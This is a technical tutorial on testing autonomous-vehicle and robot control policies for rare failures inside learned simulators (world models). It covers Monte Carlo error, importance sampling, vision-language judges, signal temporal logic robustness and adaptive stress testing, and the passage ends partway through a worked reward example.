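# Finding and Estimating Rare Failures of Control Policies Inside Learned Simulators

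## Why rare failures are tested in learned simulators

A control policy is the part of an autonomous system that turns observations into actions, such as camera images into braking or joint angles into motor commands. Before engineers put a policy into a car or a walking robot, they need to know how it fails and how often. In a mature system, the failures that matter are too rare to wait for, so testers run the policy in a simulator and search for failures. For decades, people wrote these simulators by hand from equations of motion and rules of behaviour. A learned simulator is instead a model trained on recorded data to predict the next state of the world, or the next observation, from earlier ones and the policy's actions. Much of the literature calls it a world model.

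### A car that has to brake

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) tests a car that follows another along a road. Both cars start at 70 km/h, 15 metres apart. At the end of the road the front car brakes, and the car behind must stop in time. A detector looks for obstacles in each camera image, and a controller applies the emergency brakes when the detector reports one within 10 metres. If the gap drops below 2 metres, the run counts as a crash.

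The policy here is the controller, which receives the detector's reports and outputs throttle or brake. A rollout is one complete run, here 100 steps of a twentieth of a second each. A disturbance is anything in the rollout that the tester may vary and the policy does not choose, such as the starting gap, how hard the front car brakes, or whether the detector misses the car in a given image. Innes and Ramamoorthy vary only the detector's misses. Other tests vary the weather or the behaviour of other road users, two examples from the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the field. Since a rollout has many steps, the tester usually has to choose a sequence of disturbances, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

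The nominal distribution, written $p$, gives the probability of each sequence in normal operation. Testers take it from expert judgement or fit it to data, as O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) did for highway traffic. The failure probability, written $\mu$, is the chance that a rollout under $p$ ends in a failure that the tester defined beforehand. It is meaningful only for a given $p$ and rollout length, so one crash in a million braking episodes is a different claim from one crash in a million miles.

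Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate how small $\mu$ can get with a quick calculation. Suppose the detector is right in 99% of images, the camera takes 20 images a second, and a crash requires the detector to miss the car for one full second. The probability of 20 misses in a row is then $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. This calculation greatly understates the risk because it treats successive misses as independent. A detector that fails on an odd-looking trailer in one image will probably fail on the next, nearly identical one. Still, the example shows how a system with mediocre parts can have a very low failure rate if a failure requires many errors in a row.

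### What direct testing costs

The obvious way to measure $\mu$ is plain Monte Carlo: sample $N$ sequences of disturbances from $p$, run the policy on each, and divide the number of failures by $N$. Every rollout contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance $\mu(1-\mu)$. The standard deviation of the average, as a fraction of $\mu$ itself, is therefore

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}}.$$

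For small $\mu$ this is close to $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$, where $N\mu$ is the expected number of failures. So the precision depends only on how many failures the tester sees. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. At $\mu = 10^{-6}$ that means about $10^8$ rollouts, and reducing it to 1% takes about $10^{10}$.

A simulator that plays the five-second braking episode in real time would need almost sixteen years to run it $10^8$ times. A thousand copies in parallel would finish in under six days, which is practical, but a policy ten times safer would take ten times as long to measure. Far fewer trials are practical on physical machines. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 out of 10,000 rollouts. One failure therefore takes some 2,800 rollouts on average,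 and 100 failures take 280,000. At that rate, 50 physical trials have about a 2% chance of including even one failure.

Very often, then, the tester sees no failures from which to estimate $\mu$, but can still put an upper bound on it. The chance of $n$ rollouts without a failure is $(1-\mu)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n\mu$ is about 3, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Zero failures in $n$ independent trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. They credit it to Hanley and recommend it for $n$ above 30.

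The bound is valid but weak. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran their braking scenario 10,000 times under the nominal distribution and saw no crash, so by the rule of three they could claim a failure probability below $3 \times 10^{-4}$. They then used importance sampling, which makes failures frequent and corrects for it afterwards, and estimated the probability at roughly $5 \times 10^{-15}$. That is almost eleven orders of magnitude below the bound, though the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate.

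Road testing has the same problem. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers in the United States, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If there were no deaths, they would have to drive 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years and record about 96 deaths. The rate for human drivers has hardly changed since, and the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, put it at 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

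The robotaxi operator Waymo, however, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, about the distance in the first of those two answers. That is enough to compare more common harms, and the company counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. For deaths, the evidence is weaker than the total suggests, because the $3/n$ rule requires miles without a death, all driven by one unchanged policy on one mix of roads. Strictly, a software update restarts the count. These miles also came from running the service, whereas the tester wanted to know whether to launch it.

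Formal verification tries to prove a policy safe by reasoning over every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that this approach often has difficulty scaling to large problems, and that real-world tests can be too dangerous during development. That leaves simulation, where testers can run the policy as a black box without needing to understand how it works.

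### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the work in the simulator into three tasks. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the course of events that follows from the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, and let $F$ be the set of courses that count as failures. Falsification looks for any $\mathbf{x}$ at all with $f(\mathbf{x}) \in F$. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest nominal probability:

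$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \in F.$$

The last task is to estimate the failure probability itself, the average over $p$ of an indicator that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}\right].$$

The tasks have very different requirements for $p$, and falsification can be done without it. In the braking example, a search might return a case in which the detector misses the front car in forty consecutive images. That is a real failure of the system and may reveal a design flaw, but it could be too improbable to be worth an engineer's time. Ranking failures by likelihood avoids this problem, so adaptive stress testing, a family of methods that choose the disturbances step by step, aims to find likely failures.

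Neither search yields $\mu$. The car may have many ways to crash that are each less probable than the worst one but together far more probable, and an estimate has to account for all of them. The $3/n$ bound also doesn't apply after an unsuccessful search, because the search's rollouts do not come from $p$. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure a tester can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, still presents falsification, the search for failures, and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

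### Three kinds of learned simulator

All of this works with a hand-built simulator, such as CARLA, the driving simulator Innes and Ramamoorthy used. Hand-built simulators reproduce the physics of a car well, but they do worse with things nobody can write down as an equation, such as how a driver reacts to being cut off or what a wet road looks like to a camera. Learned simulators learn those parts from recordings. To be useful for testing, a learned simulator must respond to the policy's actions, rather than just continue a video plausibly whatever the robot does. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition of a world model for robots that handle objects, which has to predict what happens under the robot's own intervention.

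The most conservative design keeps the physics engine and learns only the behavior of other road users. Older methods control traffic by replay or by rules. Replayed cars move exactly as recorded, so they cannot respond when the tested car does something new, and *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) calls the resulting evaluations unrealistic for that reason. Rule-based cars do respond, for example by keeping a set following distance, but *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) objects that rule-based and statistical methods typically treat agents as independent and so miss their interactions. Learned traffic agents imitate recorded drivers and react to one another. In *Apollo World* (2026), one model generates the joint motion of all agents as the scene changes, another adds new vehicles as the tested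 car travels on, and a fallback module handles invalid responses.

How realistic learned simulators are depends on how long the rollout lasts. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, compared learned agents with SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator that has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters in this setting. The best learned models, with up to 10 million parameters, were more realistic over 8 seconds. Over 60 seconds, their errors accumulated until cars left the road or collided, while SUMO stayed stable. This is a problem for estimating collision rates, since some of the collisions counted may be simulator errors. Realism is also hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports no consensus on what "realistic simulation" means in practice.

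A second design replaces the physics engine with a learned model of the whole system's motion, represented as a list of numbers. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one built for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its state consists of 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. A neural network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state. The simulator then feeds that prediction back in as input and repeats, 50 times for each second of walking. Because the network learns from measurements of the robot's behaviour, nobody has to work out each friction coefficient and motor delay. Such models also need little computing power; Singh trained them on a 2017 laptop without a graphics processor. When the predicted numbers are physical quantities,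 a tester can identify a fall or a collision from them fairly directly. Many models of this kind instead predict a compressed internal code, which Wang and colleagues describe as efficient for planning but hard to inspect for physical plausibility.

Many current policies take camera images as input, so a simulator that outputs only joint angles cannot test them. Given past frames and the policy's next action, a video model generates the frames that the camera would record. Hand-built simulators render scenes from geometry and textures, and the results still differ visibly from photographs. A video model learns how the world looks from footage, and it can show a robot failing without damaging a real one. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations that nonetheless generated realistic failures, such as a gripper stopping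 short of its target. Driving companies also have video models, including the Waymo World Model.

Convincing video is weak evidence that the events it shows would happen. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may generate plausible video in which contact is physically wrong or objects do not persist. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models as stand-ins for a reference system, which is the real robot or a trusted physics simulator used to check the learned one. Models that matched the reference on how often a policy succeeds did not necessarily match it on how the policy fails, or on the conditions under which success turns into failure.

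Innes and Ramamoorthy used a simpler way around the image problem. They kept CARLA for the physics and trained a small network to predict when their detector would miss a vehicle in real photographs. The network needs only the vehicle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion, so the simulator does not have to render images. It cannot represent false alarms, and it does not take weather or time of day into account.

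### The circularity

Learned simulators are appealing because they can be trained on recorded data, but recorded data contain few failures. The ANYmal D recording that Singh analysed, for example, contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. An estimate of the failure probability therefore depends most on the transitions for which the simulator had the least training data, and checking those transitions requires the failure examples that the data lack.

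Any such estimate has sampling error, which comes from the finite number of rollouts, and simulator error, which is the difference between the failure probability in the learned simulator and in the reference system. Running more simulated rollouts reduces only the sampling error. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the industrial certification company DNV, states that its statistical guarantees hold only if the simulator or test setup reflects the real system well enough. Suppose a policy fails once in $10^5$ rollouts in the reference system and once in $10^7$ in the learned simulator. Running $10^{12}$ simulated rollouts would estimate the simulator's failure probability to within a fraction of a percent, but the resulting figure of $10^{-7}$ would understate the reference system's failure probability by a factor of 100.

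## Defining the failure and the probabilities to test against

Before the first rollout, the tester has to define the set $F$ of failures and the nominal distribution $p$. A different choice of either can change the failure probability by orders of magnitude, even if the policy stays the same.

### What counts as a failure

The clearest definition of a failure is a threshold on the simulator's state. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which anyone can check from their positions.

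Even an exact threshold may not match the harm the tester cares about. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, define danger on a highway by time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their heading and speed. They measure it from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle, and score each rollout by its lowest value. The centre is still some distance from the other vehicle at impact, so crashes have positive scores too. Their example videos include crashes at 0.23, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds, and a near miss at 0.23. A threshold of 0.25 seconds would count the near miss and leave out three of the four crashes. Low thresholds mostly pick out sideswipes, which score lowest because a car's sides are closest to its centre.

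A definition of failure can also take blame into account. O'Kelly and colleagues describe a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, and doubt that anyone could write rules of fault covering all such cases. They therefore count every dangerous event, whoever caused it. That suits a regulator, since passengers get hurt either way. A developer looking for bugs may prefer to exclude crashes that no policy could have avoided, and will then estimate a lower failure probability for the same car.

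Some learned simulators include a second network that predicts when an episode ends. In Singh's ANYmal D simulator, this network's output defines a fall. Video models usually provide no state to check, so testers give the video to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

### How far to trust a video judge

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot-arm policies inside a video model and had GPT-4o score each rollout from 0 to 5. The policies' scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot trials. They then compared GPT-4o's scores on about 100 rollouts with human scores and found GPT-4o roughly one point too lenient. It sometimes rated videos as successes or near successes even though the scene hardly changed.

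These results are compatible, because a judge that overestimates success equally for every policy preserves their ranking but underestimates their failure rates. Parts of the scoring procedure also favour success. GPT-4o receives the video in two halves, at one frame per second, and the higher score counts. If the first half looks successful, GPT-4o doesn't score the second, so an object dropped late in the rollout would not affect the result.

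The rubric is also a problem for anyone counting failures, because a score of 4 covers both a policy that nearly finishes the task and a video that breaks down after the robot has touched the object. The tester needs to know which of the two happened. Giving partial credit this way does help with ranking, since the rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.970 with the rubric and 0.922 with plain success rates.

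Judges also make many mistakes on real footage. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts, most of them by real robots. The best judge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77, and GPT-4o reached 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success. On assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on whether parts made contact, none scored above 0.60. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

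Fine-tuning a judge helps mainly on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a fine-tuned judge with a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new episodes from one robot model in its training data. On episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots, it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the same model without fine-tuning.

Some judges err towards failure instead. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 rejected about 17 of 50 real successes and passed about 5 of 50 real failures. The direction of error depends partly on the judge's settings. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false successes by accepting a "yes" only when the judge gave it a probability above 0.8. Verdicts are less accurate when the video is generated. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 recovered the true outcome from 81.6% of ground-truth videos, but from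 only 64.5% and 66.4% of the videos that two world models generated for the same episodes. Some of that drop comes from videos that show the wrong outcome and some from the judge misreading them, and the accuracy figures alone can't separate the two.

For rare failures, the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $a$ of successes. The failure rate it reports is then, on average,

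$$s\mu + a(1-\mu).$$

With $\mu = 10^{-6}$ and the judge from *OSCAR*, for which $a$ is about 0.34, the reported failure rate would be about 34%. Even a judge that mislabels only one success in a thousand would overstate the failure probability about a thousandfold. By the rule of three, the tester would need about three million successes judged without an error to show that $a$ is below $10^{-6}$. Importance sampling doesn't help, because its weights restore the nominal frequency of false alarms as well as failures.

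The failures a video judge misses are unlikely to be random. Missing half of them at random would only halve the estimate, but a judge that can't recognise a failed contact leaves that whole class of failure out of the count. For rare events, a video judge is therefore better used to pick out rollouts for a person or a state-based check to confirm, and someone should also check a sample of the rollouts it passes.

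### What varies, and which variations have a density

The tester must also choose which disturbances to vary. Importance sampling draws disturbances from a proposal distribution $q$ that produces more failures than $p$, and multiplies each result by the importance weight $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$. Suppose a camera drops each frame with probability 0.01 and the tester raises this to 0.5. A dropped frame then has weight $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, a delivered frame has weight $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$, and the weight of a sequence of independent frames is the product of their weights. The tester must therefore be able to compute $p(\mathbf{x})$, or at least the ratio $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$, for the chosen disturbances.

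The tester must be able to compute the density of $p$ as well as sample from it. A tester with a library of recorded traffic can replay a recording at random, but the library gives no probability for a version in which one car brakes half a second later. Only the disturbances whose distribution the tester changes need a density, because anything left at its nominal distribution contributes the same factor to $p$ and $q$, which cancels in the ratio $p/q$.

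Initial conditions are easy to assign probabilities to, because the tester usually specifies their distribution. Sensor errors can be handled if a model gives the probability of an error in each image, as Innes and Ramamoorthy's network does for missed vehicles. That probability depends on the scene, since a detector is more likely to miss a half-hidden car. Corso and colleagues account for this by making the density of a disturbance depend on the current state, $p(x \mid s)$, so the probability of a sequence of disturbances is a product of these terms along the rollout.

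How easy it is to compute the probability of other road users' actions depends on how the model produces them. The driver network in O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for throttle and for steering, so computing the density of any action takes one line of code. The density is harder to compute for a generative model that turns random noise into a whole trajectory or video frame, because many different noise inputs might lead to nearly the same output, and adding up their probabilities is usually infeasible.

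The way out is to treat the noise itself as the disturbance. A diffusion model, the type behind many video generators, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, and some versions add a little fresh Gaussian noise at each step. Suppose the tester shifts the noise at one step by $\delta$, using $\delta + \epsilon$ where the model would normally use a standard normal $\epsilon$. The weight for that step is

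$$\frac{p}{q} = \exp\left(-\delta \cdot \epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\right),$$

and the weights multiply over the steps. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, build on this to estimate the probability of hot, dry extremes in a climate model. For events with probabilities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ they needed 9 to 1,413 times less computation than plain Monte Carlo. The formula requires Gaussian steps, which rules out some higher-order samplers.

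Subedi and colleagues prove that their estimate of the event's probability under the diffusion model is unbiased, however badly the tester chooses the shifts. The density of the noise is known exactly because a programmer chose it, but an event produced by one noise sample in a million need not happen once in a million times outside the model.

A deterministic simulator returns one next state for each history and action, so the tester can vary only the starting state and any other external inputs, such as errors added to the observations or a push on the robot. A slippery patch can't appear halfway through a rollout unless the simulator has an input for it. If the policy is also deterministic and the tester varies only the starting state, each start has exactly one outcome. Then $\mu$ is the probability, under $p$, of the starts that lead to failure, and repeating a rollout from the same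 start yields nothing new.

A simulator may also be nearly deterministic even if it appears random. Each network in the ANYmal D simulator outputs a variance for its prediction, but Singh found that the training loss is smallest when this variance is zero, so the variance collapses during training.

### A learned distribution over highway drivers

O'Kelly and colleagues' highway test shows how these choices fit together. They wanted the surrounding cars to behave like human drivers, so they trained networks to imitate vehicle trajectories from NGSim, a US government traffic dataset. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains one network to drive and a second to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. The first network improves by learning to produce driving that the second classifies as recorded.

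They trained several such driver networks and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives a new driver model. A rollout uses one draw for all five surrounding cars and gives each vehicle a random position, angle and speed. The cars then drive about 2 km of a simulated Interstate 80. The tested policy is a black box. One version relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and another steered by camera images.

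To find a proposal distribution they used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the most dangerous rollouts found so far. They limited how far the average driver weights could move, partly to keep the driving human-like and partly to keep the importance weights numerically stable. The resulting distribution boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. For the lidar policy, the estimates and standard errors were:

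| Method | Rollouts | Time-to-collision below 0.14 s | Below 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1,300,000 | $(1.2 \pm 0.3) \times 10^{-5}$ | $(1.86 \pm 0.04) \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100,000 | $(2.0 \pm 1.4) \times 10^{-5}$ | $(1.85 \pm 0.14) \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | $(2.0 \pm 0.9) \times 10^{-5}$ | $(1.64 \pm 0.14) \times 10^{-3}$ |

At the lower threshold, the plain sampling estimate comes from only two dangerous events in 100,000 rollouts. Importance sampling cuts the standard error by more than a third, and plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many rollouts to do the same. At 0.20 seconds, where events are a hundred times more common, importance sampling gives no improvement.

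For the camera policy, O'Kelly and colleagues used 50,000 rollouts to estimate the probability of falling below 0.22 seconds, and got $(5.9 \pm 1.8) \times 10^{-5}$ with importance sampling and $(11.3 \pm 4.6) \times 10^{-5}$ without. The importance-sampling estimate is lower at all four thresholds they report for this policy. This is a little worrying, because importance sampling tends to underestimate the probability of failure when the proposal distribution rarely produces some kinds of failure. But the failures counted at each threshold overlap, so the four comparisons are far from independent.

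The main result, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo, refers to the number of dangerous events per rollout after the search is over. For the lidar policy, the search ran for 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, five times as many rollouts as the subsequent estimate used. Simulations with the camera policy ran about 15 times slower, so its search ran for only 20 rounds of 1,000.

A speed-up reduces the computation needed to estimate $p$ but doesn't affect whether $p$ is right. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the probability "is only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" of road conditions and human driving "is estimable". They add that the search can still find dangerous scenarios when that distribution is wrong. This is a fair defence of the search, but it doesn't justify trusting the value of $p$.

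According to FHWA's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), a fact sheet from the US highway agency, researchers recorded the I-80 trajectories on a single day in April 2005. A table in *I-24 MOTION* (2023) lists the companion recording from Los Angeles as covering 45 minutes, 640 metres of road and 9,206 vehicles. A sample of that size would include about one driver with a habit that one driver in 10,000 has, and the recording would capture the habit only if the driver showed it within those 640 metres. The recordings can support a model of ordinary driving on those roads, but an estimate of the probability of a $10^{-5}$ event depends mostly on how the networks extrapolate from ordinary driving.

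### Variety among drivers, or ignorance about them

It is also unclear what the spread over the 404 weights represents. O'Kelly and colleagues describe it in one place as a distribution of human-like driving policies, and in another as a way of modelling uncertainty in the network's weights. The first description means that real drivers differ and the tested car will meet all sorts, while the second means that the data don't settle how people drive and each network is one guess.

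More recordings would reduce ignorance but would not make aggressive and timid drivers any more alike, which helps tell the two kinds of spread apart. The spread here looks more like ignorance, since all the networks learn to imitate the same population of drivers and differ because training settled on different weights. The fact that all five cars share one draw also suggests ignorance, because if the draws were meant to represent individual drivers, each car should get its own. If one driver in ten is aggressive and a crash requires two particular cars to have aggressive drivers, both drivers are aggressive in 1% of rollouts with separate draws and in 10% with a shared draw.

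The meaning of an average failure probability depends on whether the driver models represent different kinds of driver or guesses about one population. Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the failure probability under driver model $\theta$, and suppose there are ten equally weighted models. Nine give $10^{-7}$ and one gives $10^{-5}$, so the average is about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$. If the models represent ten kinds of driver, met in equal proportions, a fleet will fail about 1.1 times per million episodes. If they are ten equally likely guesses about one population, the fleet's failure rate is either $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-5}$. Neither is close to the average, and there is a 10% chance that the true rate is about nine times the average.

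In the second case, the average is still the right probability for someone betting on the next single episode, and an insurer interested only in expected losses could use it. But failures across a fleet are no longer independent, because every car faces the same true $\theta$. Over a million episodes, the chance of no failures is about 34% if the spread is variety and about 81% if it is ignorance. Under ignorance, the fleet would look safer than predicted in about nine cases out of ten and would have around ten failures in the other one.

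The tester should average over variety and keep ignorance separate by fixing one plausible driver model, estimating $\mu(\theta)$ with all the ordinary randomness included, repeating this for other models, and reporting the range. The search should also keep the two separate. If the weights represent ignorance, a search that shifts them looks for the plausible model of human driving under which the policy does worst. The result is useful, but it isn't a rare event that will eventually happen on the road.

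The range may be too narrow, because networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. The ANYmal D simulator estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among five output heads, which share most of one network. Singh found that this disagreement ranked prediction errors well, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

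### A running example

A small invented example avoids most of these difficulties, so simulator error can be studied alone. The policy drives a car that follows another along a road, and an episode is one trip of fixed length. The car in front may brake hard, the road may have a slippery patch at the critical point, and the camera may drop several frames in a row. Each event has probability 0.01 per episode, independently of the others. The policy can handle any two of them but crashes when all three occur together. A crash means the gap between the cars reaches zero, so no judge is needed.

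The disturbance is a list of three yes-or-no values, with a density that anyone can compute, and the true failure probability is

$$\mu = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}.$$

| Events in the episode | Probability | Expected number in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970299 | 970,299 |
| One | 0.029403 | 29,403 |
| Two | 0.000297 | 297 |
| All three (crash) | 0.000001 | 1 |

Independence matters here, as it did for the detector's successive misses in the braking test. Suppose that in bad weather a slippery road raises the chance of hard braking from 1% to 5%, and separately raises the chance of dropped frames by the same amount. Each event could still have an overall probability of 0.01, but the failure probability would be $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 25 times the value under independence. The original example assumes that the events are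 independent and that the tester knows $p$ exactly.

The tester does not know how the reference system responds to the combination of events. Suppose the learned simulator trains on 10,000 recorded episodes. They contain about 100 cases of hard braking, 100 slippery patches and 100 runs of dropped frames, which is enough to learn each event on its own. Only about three episodes contain two events at once, and there is a 99% chance that none contains all three.

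## Searching for failures: falsification and adaptive stress testing

The running example is easy to search because its three events have only eight combinations. A tester can run the policy on each and see which one ends in a crash. Real tests are much larger. If each event could start or not start at each of 50 steps, there would be $2^{150}$ sequences, about $10^{45}$. The tester can't run them all, so they need a way to tell which of two harmless rollouts came closer to a crash.

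### From a requirement to a score

Falsification therefore replaces a pass-or-fail result with a number that falls as a rollout gets closer to failure. Corso and colleagues call this number a cost function, $c(\mathbf{x})$. The tester searches for disturbances that minimise it, and any rollout that scores below a set threshold is a failure. For collisions, a common choice is the smallest gap during the rollout. O'Kelly and colleagues instead use the lowest time-to-collision.

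Suppose the smallest gap in the running example is 12 metres on a trip with no events, 8 metres with one event, 3 metres with two, and zero with all three. Seven of the eight combinations of events end without a crash, so a tester who records only crashes can't tell them apart. Recording the gap lets the tester add one event, see the gap shrink, keep that event and add another.

Some requirements involve several conditions or their timing. Testers often write these in signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons such as $d < 10$ using "and", "or" and "not", along with operators for time such as "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$). The requirement that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision becomes

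$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100),$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet.

The robustness of a rollout measures how far it is from violating such a formula. Each comparison becomes a margin, so $d_h < 500$ becomes $500 - d_h$. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. For the aircraft this gives

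$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

Here is the calculation for an invented encounter, sampled at four moments:

| Time (s) | $d_h$ | $d_v$ | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 50 | 2,500 | −50 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 900 | 150 | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| 30 | 400 | 180 | −100 | 80 | **80** |
| 40 | 1,500 | 20 | 1,000 | −80 | 1,000 |

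The robustness is 80. It is positive, so the encounter meets the requirement, but at 30 seconds the aircraft were already too close horizontally and had only 80 feet of vertical margin left. A negative value would mean a near mid-air collision. Slides by the Toyota Research Institute of North America show two signals that both satisfy the same formula, one with robustness 5 and the other with 0.5. A yes-or-no check gives both the same result, whereas a search would continue from the second, which is closer to violating the formula.

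Robustness can also mislead a search when the quantities differ in scale. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the robustness at that moment is 2,500 whether they are 800 feet apart vertically or 50, so it doesn't reflect how much closer they are in altitude. Dividing each margin by its limit helps here, since the same change then lowers the value from 7 to 5. Corso and colleagues note that normalising in general requires the range of each variable, which the tester may not know. The minimum and maximum also put kinks in the function, which makes it harder to optimise.

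### Minimising the score

The simplest method draws disturbance sequences at random and keeps the one with the lowest score. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to one sequence. It keeps every change that lowers the score, and keeps a change that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which lets it escape a local minimum. Evolutionary algorithms maintain a population of sequences, combine the ones with low scores and randomly alter the results. Bayesian optimisation is suited to rollouts that take a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries disturbances whose predicted score is low or very uncertain.

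These methods need only a score from the simulator, so they work even if its internal state is inaccessible. But they treat a whole sequence of disturbances as a single point in a huge space. Planning methods use partial rollouts instead. A rapidly exploring random tree, for example, grows branches from the starting state towards randomly chosen states. This requires a measure of distance between states, which is hard to define when a state mixes speeds, angles and on-off switches.

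A search for the lowest score can also return failures too unlikely to matter. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) searched for the most likely failure instead.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) turns the search into a sequential decision problem. The searcher acts as an opponent of the policy, and the policy is simply part of the world that the opponent faces. At each step the searcher observes the state $s$, which covers both the policy and its surroundings, and chooses a disturbance $x$. The simulator computes the next state, and the searcher receives a reward:

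$$
R(s,x) =
\begin{cases}
R_E & \text{if the rollout has ended in a failure} \\
-d & \text{if it has ended without one} \\
\log p(x \mid s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the rollout came to failing, such as the smallest separation between two aircraft. The third line penalizes the searcher for every unlikely disturbance, since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number.

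With no discounting of later rewards, the total for a rollout of $T$ steps that ends in failure is

$$G = R_E + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = R_E + \log \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The product is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, or its density if the disturbances are continuous. Because $R_E$ is the same for every failure and the logarithm is an increasing function, the failing rollout with the highest total is also the most likely one. This step requires only that the logarithm is increasing. Lee and colleagues attribute it to convexity, but the logarithm is concave.

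The bonus must also be large enough for failures to outscore ordinary rollouts. The running example, with the gaps assumed above, shows what happens otherwise:

| Events | Log-likelihood | Smallest gap (m) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.03 | 12 | −12.03 |
| One | −4.63 | 8 | −12.63 |
| Two | −9.22 | 3 | −12.22 |
| All three (crash) | −13.82 | 0 | $R_E - 13.82$ |

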